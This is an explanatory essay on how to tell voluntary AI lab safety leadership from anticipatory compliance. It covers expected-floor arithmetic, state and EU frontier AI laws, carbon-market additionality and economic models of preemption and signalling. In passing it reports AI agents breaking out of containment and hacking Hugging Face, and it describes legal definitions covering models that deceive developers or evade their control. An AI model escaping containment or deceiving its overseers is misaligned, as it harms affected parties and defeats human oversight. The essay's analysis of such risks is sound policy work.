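# Voluntary safety leadership or anticipatory compliance: how to judge AI lab announcements

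## What it means to go beyond what the law would force

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI company that it will do, or refrain from doing, something to reduce the risks of its models. Companies began making these commitments when few laws dealt with the most capable models. Legislatures have since started to write such laws, which makes each new commitment harder to interpret. A company that promises to test its models for dangerous abilities may be taking on a burden it could have avoided, or it may be starting months before a law requires it to.

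The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes need a more precise definition, so California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) counts a company as a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, the law separately defines "large" frontier developers as those with annual gross revenues above $500 million, and its compliance requirements focus mainly on them.

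### The forms commitments take

The most detailed kind of commitment is the safety framework, a published document in which a company sets out how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do at each level of risk. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a document. Most of these frameworks set thresholds. OpenAI's, for example, defines a "High" level of capability, which a model reaches if it could give a novice real help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

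In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed with the British and South Korean governments to publish safety frameworks. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), they also pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

A decision about release can also be a commitment. Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that most of the seven companies that made pledges to the White House in July 2023 were reluctant at the time to let anyone download and modify their models, and that some cited the danger of misuse. Finally, companies endorse or oppose bills. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The proposal put Anthropic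 at odds with its competitors, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

Outsiders have little control over the labs' voluntary commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, rates the institutional design of these commitments the weakest in its sample. The companies define what safety means, evaluate themselves against that definition and revise it alone. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. A revision doesn't necessarily mean a company is backsliding, and the 2024 pledge expressly allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. But an outsider judging a commitment has to specify the version and date.

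### One pledge in three legal situations

The legal floor is what the law requires of a company on a given date, and it changes over time. In September 2023, companies were free to choose whether to publish a safety framework. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it, so in California merely publishing a framework no longer goes beyond the legal floor for those companies.

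Other laws can still apply where no AI statute does. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford cites a political consultant who used a cloned voice of President Biden in calls to New Hampshire voters. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 telephone law. Wildeford adds that courts deciding negligence cases often look at what similar companies do. Once most developers have voluntarily adopted a precaution, omitting it can therefore expose a developer to liability for negligence.

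The expected floor is what an informed observer on that date would expect the law to require within a stated period, with each possible requirement weighted by its probability.

A hypothetical case shows why a pledge must be compared with both current law and laws under consideration. A lab announces that it will pay an outside firm to audit its safety practices every year and will publish the results. No law requires this. If no legislature is considering such a law either, the pledge goes beyond both. It is voluntary safety leadership if the lab carries it out and did not make it to avoid or shape legislation.

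If a bill requiring yearly audits has a comfortable majority and the governor has promised to sign it, the lab's announcement is largely anticipatory compliance, which means doing early what it expects the law to require soon. The lab may gain a good deal from moving first, since it can choose its auditor before demand rises and take public credit for an expense it was about to bear anyway.

Suppose instead that the vote is close, and that the lab's lobbyists give the announcement to undecided legislators as evidence that the industry needs no statute. This is preemptive self-regulation, which means doing something voluntarily so that a stricter law does not pass. The press release could be identical to the one the lab would have issued if there were no bill. A lab can also prepare for the bill while hoping to defeat it.

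Companies can try to shape the law more directly by drafting it. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated its own federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation later. The invented audit pledge raised the same worry, that a measure that improves on today's law may still provide less protection than the law that would otherwise have passed.

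### Measuring the excess

A little arithmetic makes the comparison explicit. Suppose that a bill would require level L of some safety practice, that it has probability p of binding the company by date T, and that the law at present requires level L₀. Then

expected floor = pL + (1 − p)L₀

and the excess of a commitment is its own level minus that figure.

In this example, the level is the number of outside audits per year. The law now requires none, so L₀ = 0, and the bill would require one, so L = 1. If the bill has an 80% chance of binding by the chosen date, the expected floor is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and a pledge of one audit a year exceeds it by 0.2. If the chance is only 10%, the expected floor is 0.1, and the same pledge exceeds it by 0.9.

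A commitment can add to that figure in several ways:

| Pledge, with the bill at 80% | Level pledged | Expected floor | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the bill: one audit a year | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Stricter: two audits a year | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Earlier: yearly audits for four years, where the bill would bind only in the last two | 4 in total | 1.6 in total | 2.4 in total |
| Wider: yearly audits of all five of the lab's models, where the bill covers three | 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

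Two of the early pledge's 2.4 extra audits come from lead time, the period between when a company adopts a practice and when a law requires it. The other 0.4 comes from the chance that the bill fails.

The probability p that a requirement will become law is hard to estimate. SB 53 once required independent audits starting in 2030. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, its sponsors responded to opposition by dropping that requirement and raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. An observer who had assumed the earlier text would become law would have wrongly given a company no credit for promising yearly audits from 2030. When a bill may pass in several versions, the observer multiplies each version's level by its probability and adds the results. With a 50% chance of yearly audits, a 30% chance of an audit every second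 year and a 20% chance of no audits, the expected floor is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65 audits a year. The observer also needs to state the date T, because almost any popular requirement looks likely to become law over a long enough period.

The formula also assumes that the lab keeps its promise. If the bill passes, the lab must hold the audits anyway, so the promise matters only in the 20% of cases where the bill fails. If the lab has a 50% chance of dropping the audits in those cases, the excess falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

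The pledge may itself change p. Suppose the announcement cuts the bill's chances from 80% to 50%. An observer who uses the new figure will calculate an excess of 0.5 instead of 0.2, and so credit the lab for making the bill less likely to pass. The right figure is the probability just before the announcement. Even that leaves out the effect on other labs. If the bill would have covered four more labs, none of which holds audits voluntarily, each loses 0.3 expected audits a year. The pledge then adds 0.2 expected audits at the lab that made it and removes 1.2 elsewhere, a net loss of one a year.

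Voluntary action can also make a law more likely. Wildeford argues that showing a practice to be workable in a voluntary setting is crucial to its later adoption into law. If the lab's audits go well and raise the bill's chances from 80% to 90%, the four other labs gain 0.4 expected audits between them, and the net effect is a gain of 0.6 expected audits. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the White House pledges of 2023 would prove "a building block for or a blocker to regulation", or in terms of the formula, whether the change in p would be positive or negative.

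### The test used in carbon markets

Carbon markets have dealt with a similar problem for years. A carbon credit certifies that a project has cut greenhouse gas emissions, and the buyer uses it in place of cutting its own. If the project would have gone ahead anyway, the buyer has paid for nothing and total emissions end up higher. Credits must therefore come from projects that are additional, which the Carbon Offset Guide's *What Makes a Higher-Quality Carbon Credit?* defines as projects that would not have occurred without the incentive of credit revenue. For instance, California requires landfill operators to capture and destroy methane, so a project that does this at a California landfill is not additional.

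The United Nations applies this test in the crediting mechanism it runs under the Paris Agreement. Under the UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, in force since May 2026, a project must go beyond what law or regulation requires. It fails if a law requires the activity, either directly or by ruling out the alternatives. Legal requirements include consent agreements, such as a company's deal with a government to take some action to avoid court. By the same reasoning, an AI lab that accepts outside audits to settle a lawsuit would earn no credit for them.

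Under the UN standard, a project that goes beyond the law must also be one that would not have happened without the mechanism's incentives. Some projects pay for themselves, as energy-saving lighting often does, and would have happened anyway. Similarly, an AI lab's audits might exceed every legal requirement but still be something its largest customers would have insisted on. For AI commitments, additionality is therefore the part of an action that would not have happened without the company's voluntary decision. Measuring the excess over the expected floor subtracts only what the law would have forced.

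The legal half of the test works well for existing laws but badly for expected ones, because it allows only a pass or a fail. A lab's pledge that matches an audit bill would pass in full the day before the governor signs the bill and fail the day after, even though the lab's behaviour and everyone's expectations have hardly changed. The UN standard counts only binding mandates and may postpone the legal check until a project's crediting period comes up for renewal. California's offset rules, as given in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, let a project listed before a new law took effect keep earning credits until its current period ends. That is fair to investors who built in good faith, but applying the same rule to AI labs would encourage anticipatory compliance, since a company could earn years of credit by acting a week before the statute took effect.

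Carbon analysts have noticed the difficulty. The Carbon Credit Quality Initiative's *Application of the methodology for assessing the quality of carbon credits* considered manure projects in China, where the government had set non-binding targets for manure use. It treated a legal requirement as plausible because legislation might follow to support the targets. Carbon Offset Guide recommends judging the risk that a project is non-additional, even though crediting programmes must decide yes or no. *Partial Additionality* (2025), a law journal article, proposes a discount rate for projects that are only partly additional. The expected floor applies this kind of discount to pending law. If a bill has an 80% chance of passing, a pledge that merely matches it loses 80% of its credit.

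### Effect and motive

Whether a commitment changed anything is a separate question from why the company made it. A lab whose leaders sincerely believe in audits may announce them a month before a statute requires them, which adds only one month of auditing. A more cynical lab may announce audits to stop a bill that would never have passed, but if it carries them out, it adds years of auditing that the law would not have required.

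In *What is Additionality?*, Gillenwater (2012) criticised the usual definitions of additionality as circular because they do not specify which intervention is supposed to have caused the action. Arguments about AI labs often fail to specify this too. If a lab starts audits out of fear of a bill, the audits are a real effect, but the bill's sponsors deserve the credit. Someone who praises the lab and someone who dismisses the audits as forced may agree on every fact but have different causes in mind.

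Motive is also much harder to observe. Only a carbon project's developer knows whether credit revenue was decisive, and every developer has reason to say it was. AI companies likewise have reason to call their commitments voluntary. Outsiders must infer motive from conduct, especially from costly signals, which are acts that a company with other priorities would not find worthwhile. The inference is useful because motive helps predict what a company will do once the bill has failed.

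That prediction matters more to some people than to others. An employee deciding whether to spend five years at a lab needs to know what its leaders care about, because the employee will face choices that no published promise covers. In 2018, after staff protested against a military project, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Wildeford, it formally withdrew that promise in 2025. An employee who had read the promise as a lasting statement of values would have wrongly expected Google to keep it.

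A hospital that buys access to a model can mostly ignore the lab's motives. It needs to know which protections will apply for the length of its contract, and one required by law may suit it better than a voluntary one because the supplier can't withdraw it at will. An investor mainly cares about the lab's costs relative to its competitors'. If a statute will soon require audits of every lab, a lab that commits to them now has only paid early. But a commitment far above the expected legal minimum is a lasting expense that rivals don't share, and the lab has to recoup it through a better reputation or lower legal risk.

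Legislators have the broadest question because they need to know how much auditing the whole industry would do without a law requiring it. They can learn little from one willing lab's audits about labs that have promised nothing. They also need to know whether even the willing lab would continue its audits if they voted the bill down.

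## What the law requires of frontier developers, and what is expected next

Four laws now specifically cover the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already apply to developers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays its most demanding duties until 2028.

The three state laws share so much wording that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as one regulatory template, which California adopted first. All three address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological,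 radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

### Dates, duties and penalties

Published summaries disagree on when these laws apply, so the statutes are the better guide. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives January 2027 as the date SB 53 starts to apply. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives no start date for developers' duties. GovBuddy's *SB 53* explains that California bills without a start date normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so these duties began on 1 January 2026. The 2027 dates in the statute are deadlines for state agencies, such as the deadline to start publishing a yearly report on safety incidents.

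New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that it would be amended, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amending law followed on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, but the amended text from the New York State Senate moves the date to 1 January 2027.

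Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 6 July 2026 as the date the Illinois act was signed, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July. The dates when its requirements start matter more. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the safety framework and yearly audit are required from 1 January 2028. Incident reports and the reports that accompany a new model have no separate start date, so they are required when the act takes effect in 2027. Read literally, the act requires a large developer that releases a model in 2027 to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. California's law fills that gap because it already requires the same company to have a framework.

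The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those providers a year later. The Act states the duties broadly, and a Code of Practice gives the details for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must meet the Act's requirements another way. Signing is mostly a choice of how to comply, so it should count for little as voluntary leadership.

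| As of December 2026 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 | June 2024; Code published July 2025 |
| Binding from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
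| Models | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, or designated by the EU's AI Office; lighter duties from 10^23 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Any provider of such a model |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly | Same, but describe practices "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 | Code signatories write one and update it |
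| Risk assessment | Publish summaries at release; send the state summaries on internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries at release | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on severity |
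| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; anonymous internal channel | No provision | No retaliation; anonymous internal channel | Mainly a separate EU directive |
| Outside audit | None, but disclose any role of outside evaluators | None, but same disclosure | Yearly, from 2028 | Under the Code, outside evaluation with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

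The state penalties are small for the companies that face them. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million. The states' penalty clauses also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must publish a basic report when it releases the model and must report serious incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under these clauses for failing to do so.

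The state laws also leave the contents of a framework largely to the company. SB 53 lists ten subjects a framework must address, including risk thresholds, security for unreleased models and the use of outside evaluators. It does not set the level of danger at which a company should hold a model back, or the number of evaluators it should hire. A company can address outside testing by promising only to "consider" it, so a promise of two weeks of outside testing before every release goes well beyond the legal minimum.

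SB 53's rule on reporting incidents is also narrow. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An incident that injures nobody and causes no catastrophe is reportable only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke it. A lab that promises to disclose every serious intrusion by its agents is therefore promising much more than California requires.

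### Models below the compute threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations goes back to an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023, when training compute was a reasonable guide to which models were most capable. Compute is now a much poorer guide. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in a post on X.

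Like SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to pretrain and another 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning comes to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. Anthropic's figure also includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification from McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). So the models in question appear to fall below the threshold as the statutes define it.

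Under the statutes, a single model above the threshold makes its company a frontier developer, even if the company never releases it. Nearly all the duties then concern only the company's frontier models. The framework must apply to these models, and the company must publish a risk summary when it releases one and report incidents that involve one.

A lab that has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and another with 6 × 10^25 is a frontier developer because of the larger model. It can still release the smaller model in California without assessing it under the framework, publishing anything about its risks or reporting an incident it causes. The statute encourages reports on such models but does not require them. If the lab had trained only the smaller model, none of the three state laws would apply to it, however high its revenue.

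SB 53 makes one exception in its whistleblower chapter, which defines catastrophic risk by reference to any "foundation model", a broad class of general-purpose models with no compute threshold. An employee responsible for safety at the two-model lab is therefore protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from the smaller model. The bill the Illinois General Assembly passed has a parallel section, but it protects less because the bill defines catastrophic risk only for frontier models. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

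A company could also get a capable small model by distillation, which is training it on the outputs of a larger one. The state definitions don't clearly count the larger model's compute towards the smaller model's total. CSIS recounts that an earlier version of New York's RAISE had a separate tier for distilled models, which legislators removed. The EU counts more broadly, as a recital to the AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The AI Office can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

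The legal requirements for the lab's smaller model depend heavily on jurisdiction. At 6 × 10^25 operations, the model is well above the European threshold of 10^25, so the lab must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The United States requires almost none of this. Publishing a full safety report on the model would exceed American requirements, but European law may already require much of the testing behind it.

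Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above the 10^26 threshold. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put only three models above it (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers seldom publish the true figures, and McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind Claude models. His statement covers "most" of the year's models, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If either did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and the framework duty applies to that model. An observer who can't settle the matter can treat it as another probability. If a model has a 40% chance of being above the threshold, the legal floor for publishing its risk assessment is 0.4.

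The gap may not last. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it still describes models at the frontier, but the legislature would have to make any change. New York's new oversight office can move faster on some points because the act lets it consider additional reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

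### When a company's own promise becomes enforceable

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own published framework breaks the law, and California's attorney general can sue it for a civil penalty. The same rule takes effect in New York in January 2027 and in Illinois in 2028. A company's voluntary promise can therefore become a legal duty, while its competitors remain free to promise less.

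Suppose a lab's framework says that outside experts will test every frontier model for two weeks before release. No legislature requires these tests, but the lab now breaks the law if it skips them. The same promise in a blog post has a weaker legal effect. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the lab could be penalized if it never meant to run the tests. But if it made the promise in good faith and on reasonable grounds, it could probably abandon the tests later without penalty.

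Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the idea behind the law as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise credits mandated transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments. How well this works depends on how easily developers can revise those commitments, and the law lets them change their frameworks at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading of the statute, the lab in the example could delete its testing promise on 1 March, release an untested model on 2 March, and publish the revision and its justification on 31 March, without being required to run the tests.

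If a lab promises to apply its framework to everything it trains, that promise is harder to enforce for smaller models. The statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and outside the whistleblower chapter it defines those risks in terms of frontier models. The attorney general would therefore have to argue that a breach involving a smaller model still counts as a failure to comply with the framework. The penalty clause is broad enough to support that argument, but the definitions favour the company.

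A lab that adds the two-week test does so voluntarily, and it deserves credit as of that date for whatever goes beyond the expected legal minimum. Running the tests a year later is partly compliance with the law, so it is weaker evidence of the lab's priorities than the original decision was. Where a lab puts a promise is also informative. If the framework is the obvious place for a pledge and the lab leaves it out, the lab has avoided a legal risk that would have been small if it meant to keep the pledge.

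### The federal position

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and the Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so SB 53 remains in force except where a court strikes it down or federal law preempts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer.

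The administration became more interested in safety after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of a possible order that would put future models through a process to prove them safe before release. The much weaker order that the president issued in June lets companies choose whether to give the government access to their models before release.

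The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, has signed agreements on pre-release evaluation with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements are voluntary, so they don't add to what the law requires. But if one of these five companies announces government testing that its agreement already provides for, it is repeating an existing commitment.

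The government can also act without a new AI statute. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable. The legal requirements for those two models became stricter in a day, and there was no bill in Congress from which observers could have predicted the change.

Three proposals in Congress after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses, would go much further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

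Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some harms to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

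The new Congress convenes in January 2027, and any bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

### A range for the expected floor

These outcomes can't be given exact probabilities, so an observer can choose a low and a high estimate for each one and check whether the verdict on a pledge is the same under both. Each estimate has to be for a specific practice, model and date. The figures below are illustrative judgements for the end of 2028, on the scale used earlier, where 1 means the law certainly requires the practice.

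| Practice | Required in December 2026? | Expected floor, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for a model above 10^26 | Yes | 0.9 to 1 |
| The same for a model at 6 × 10^25, under US law | No | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Yearly independent audit of compliance with the framework | No | 0.6 to 0.95 |
| Government approval before release | No | 0.02 to 0.2 |

The framework duty is already in force in California and two more states will soon add it, so only federal preemption or a successful lawsuit is likely to remove it. The audit duty is less secure, even though Illinois has enacted it. Legislators in California and New York dropped similar clauses, and New York's delay of the RAISE Act shows that a signed law can still change before it takes effect. The low estimate of 0.6 reflects a 40% chance that Illinois, Congress or a court delays or removes the audit duty, and the high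 estimate of 0.95 reflects a 5% chance.

The legal minimum for smaller models will rise only if a state or Congress changes who is covered. California's coming review makes such a change plausible, but CSIS's survey gives reason for caution. It found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

Government approval is the furthest from becoming a legal requirement, and it would need an act of Congress. If the act took effect 18 months after signing, as most of the SAFE AI Act would, the president would have to sign it by the end of June 2027 for it to bind before 2029. The three proposals also compete, so adding separate optimistic estimates for each would overstate the total. If Congress has a 20% chance of passing one of them in time, and a quarter of that chance is for a version that requires approval, the expected floor for approval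 is 0.05.

A federal law could also weaken the minimum requirements. The three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, but the administration wants federal law to preempt them, and a compromise might replace Illinois's audit requirement with a national rule that doesn't require audits. Forecasts of what the law will require should account for this possibility separately.

Suppose a lab with models above the threshold pledges one independent audit in 2027 and another in 2028. The expected floor is zero audits in 2027, when no law requires one, and between 0.6 and 0.95 in 2028. The pledge therefore exceeds the floor by 1.05 to 1.4 audits over the two years, mostly because of the 2027 audit. A lab whose audits start in 2028 exceeds the floor by only 0.05 to 0.4 over the same period, which is close to pure anticipatory compliance.

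A pledge to apply the framework to a model at 6 × 10^25 operations is better, and exceeds the American floor by 0.6 to 0.9. If the lab also offers that model in Europe, the observer has to subtract whatever the AI Act already requires. The lab must already evaluate the model for European regulators, so it gets credit only for what it adds, such as publishing the full results or letting outsiders check them.

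These estimates will soon need revising, because California's recommendations on the threshold are due the day the New York and Illinois acts take effect. If the state proposes to cover smaller models and legislators take up the idea, the expected floor for those models will rise. A lab that made its pledge in December 2026 should keep the credit based on the earlier range, but a lab that makes the same pledge after the recommendations come out should get less credit.

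## Economic models of why firms do more than the law asks

An estimate of the expected floor shows how much a pledge adds to the law, but a company can have several reasons for going further. Economists have modelled these reasons for decades, mostly for polluting industries, and most of their models assume that companies care only about profit. The models help us judge AI labs because different profit motives lead to different predictions about when a company makes a promise, how strict the promise is and which laws the company supports.

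### Volunteering to keep a law away

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a prominent model of preemptive self-regulation, which the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in 2000. It has three stages:

1. The firms in a polluting industry choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none.
2. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise for a law. Organising is expensive because people have to learn how the pollution affects them, find out which remedies would work and agree on a strategy. If they go ahead, consumers and firms both spend money on lobbying, and their spending determines how much more the government makes the firms cut.
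3. The firms compete in the market, with production costs that rise with the total cut.

The firms can predict what consumers will do. Consumers have to pay for a campaign to get a law, which reduces what the law is worth to them. The firms can therefore offer less than the law would require and still leave consumers no reason to campaign.

A simplified example, not from the paper, illustrates this with one firm and a law whose strictness is fixed in advance rather than set by lobbying. Suppose the law would require a safety level of 10. Each unit of safety is worth 10 to the public and costs the firm 5, and a campaign for the law would cost the public 40.

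If the public campaigns for a law, it gets a safety level of 10, worth 100, and pays 40 for the campaign, which leaves 60. If the firm volunteers a level of 6, the public gets 60 anyway, so it does not campaign. The firm pays 30 instead of the 50 the law would have cost it, and the public is no worse off.

When organising costs 100 or more, a campaign isn't worthwhile even if the firm does nothing, so the firm volunteers nothing. Organising can also cost so little that preemption is too expensive for the firm, but that doesn't happen in the simplified example. Even if organising costs only 10, the firm has to volunteer 9 units but still saves 5 compared with the law.

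The lower limit appears once the example lets consumers keep whatever the firms have volunteered and lobby for more, as the full model does. Suppose a campaign adds 10 units if the firm has volunteered nothing, and half a unit less for every unit volunteered. If organising a campaign costs 40, the firm would have to volunteer 12 units to deter one. That would cost it 60, so it prefers to let the law pass and pay 50. If organising costs 60, volunteering 8 units is enough, because a campaign would add only 6 more, worth 60 to consumers. The firm pays 40 and avoids the law. In this version, preemption saves the firm money only if organising a campaign costs between 50 and 100.

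Maxwell and colleagues found that there is always an upper limit on the organising costs at which firms preempt a law, but not always a lower one. If consumers would have to spend heavily on lobbying to win, firms can sometimes preempt a law even when organising is free.

Cheaper campaigning therefore increases voluntary effort up to a point, but beyond that point it may end voluntary effort altogether. After California enacted SB 53, campaigners in other states could copy its text, which probably made their campaigns cheaper. AI labs might respond with more generous pledges at first, and later stop volunteering anything because they expect a law whatever they do.

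The paper also shows that successful preemption can benefit both sides. In the second version of the example, with organising costs of 60, the public gets 80 from the firm's voluntary measures. Without them, it would have had only 40 left after paying for its campaign. The general result requires that neither side's lobbying much affects how well the other's works.

However, the result compares preemption only with the law that lobbying would have produced. Maxwell and colleagues show that such a law is too weak when consumers outnumber firms, because each consumer is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. Voluntary measures can fall even further short of what is best for society. The model also includes only the people who could have campaigned. A pledge that satisfies the groups pressing for an AI law may do little for people elsewhere who would bear the same risks.

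Firms can preempt a law more easily when they act together. Each would prefer its rivals to make the voluntary cuts, since large cuts lead to a weaker law for everyone. Firms acting separately will still match one another's small cuts, because each knows that the law will come if it stops. Firms that can agree on a common level can make larger cuts, so the paper argues that antitrust policy should let them coordinate. The 2024 pledge by sixteen AI companies to publish safety frameworks could have come from this kind of coordination or from a shared concern about risk, and the fact that they acted jointly doesn't show which.

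When a firm successfully preempts a law, the law is never passed. In the first example, the law was certain to pass until the firm acted, so the expected floor was 10 and the firm, at level 6, fell short of it by 4. Someone who looks at the industry later will see a firm at level 6 where the law requires nothing, and may credit it with all 6 units. The absence of a law therefore doesn't show that a company acted disinterestedly. An observer has to find out how likely the law was beforehand, as Maxwell and colleagues did when they used membership of conservation groups to estimate the regulatory threat behind cuts in toxic releases.

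### What a pledge reveals about a company

A costly pledge can also show outsiders what a company cares about. The idea comes from economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. Employers in the model can't see which applicants are able, but able applicants find it easier to get a degree. If the higher wage for graduates is worth the effort only to able applicants, only they will get degrees. Employers can then use a degree as evidence of ability, even if the courses taught nothing useful.

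Suppose there are two types of AI lab. A committed lab would have done much of the promised safety work anyway, so a pledge costs it 2. An indifferent lab has to move staff from products it cares about more, so the same pledge costs it 8. Pledging gives either lab a reputation worth 5.

| | Committed lab | Indifferent lab |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the pledge | 2 | 8 |
| Net gain with reputation worth 5 | 3 | −3 |
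| Net gain if the pledge also averts legal costs worth 4 | 7 | 1 |

Without a legal threat, only the committed lab pledges, so an observer can be sure that any lab that pledges is committed. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. If the pledge also averts legal costs worth 4, both types pledge, which is a pooling equilibrium. An observer who began by thinking that 30% of labs were committed should still think there is a 30% chance that a lab that pledges is committed.

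This example assumes that the reputation stays worth 5 even when every lab pledges. A sceptical audience would give less credit. Suppose the reputation is worth 5 multiplied by the chance that a pledging lab is committed. If every lab pledged, it would be worth only 1.5. The indifferent lab would then gain 5.5 from a pledge that costs 8, so it would not pledge.

About 11% of indifferent labs pledge, so a pledge has an 80% chance of coming from a committed lab. The reputation is then worth 4, which together with the averted legal costs exactly covers an indifferent lab's cost of 8. The pledge still provides information, though less than before. If the averted legal costs rise to 7, indifferent labs pledge even when the audience is sceptical, and a pledge again provides no information.

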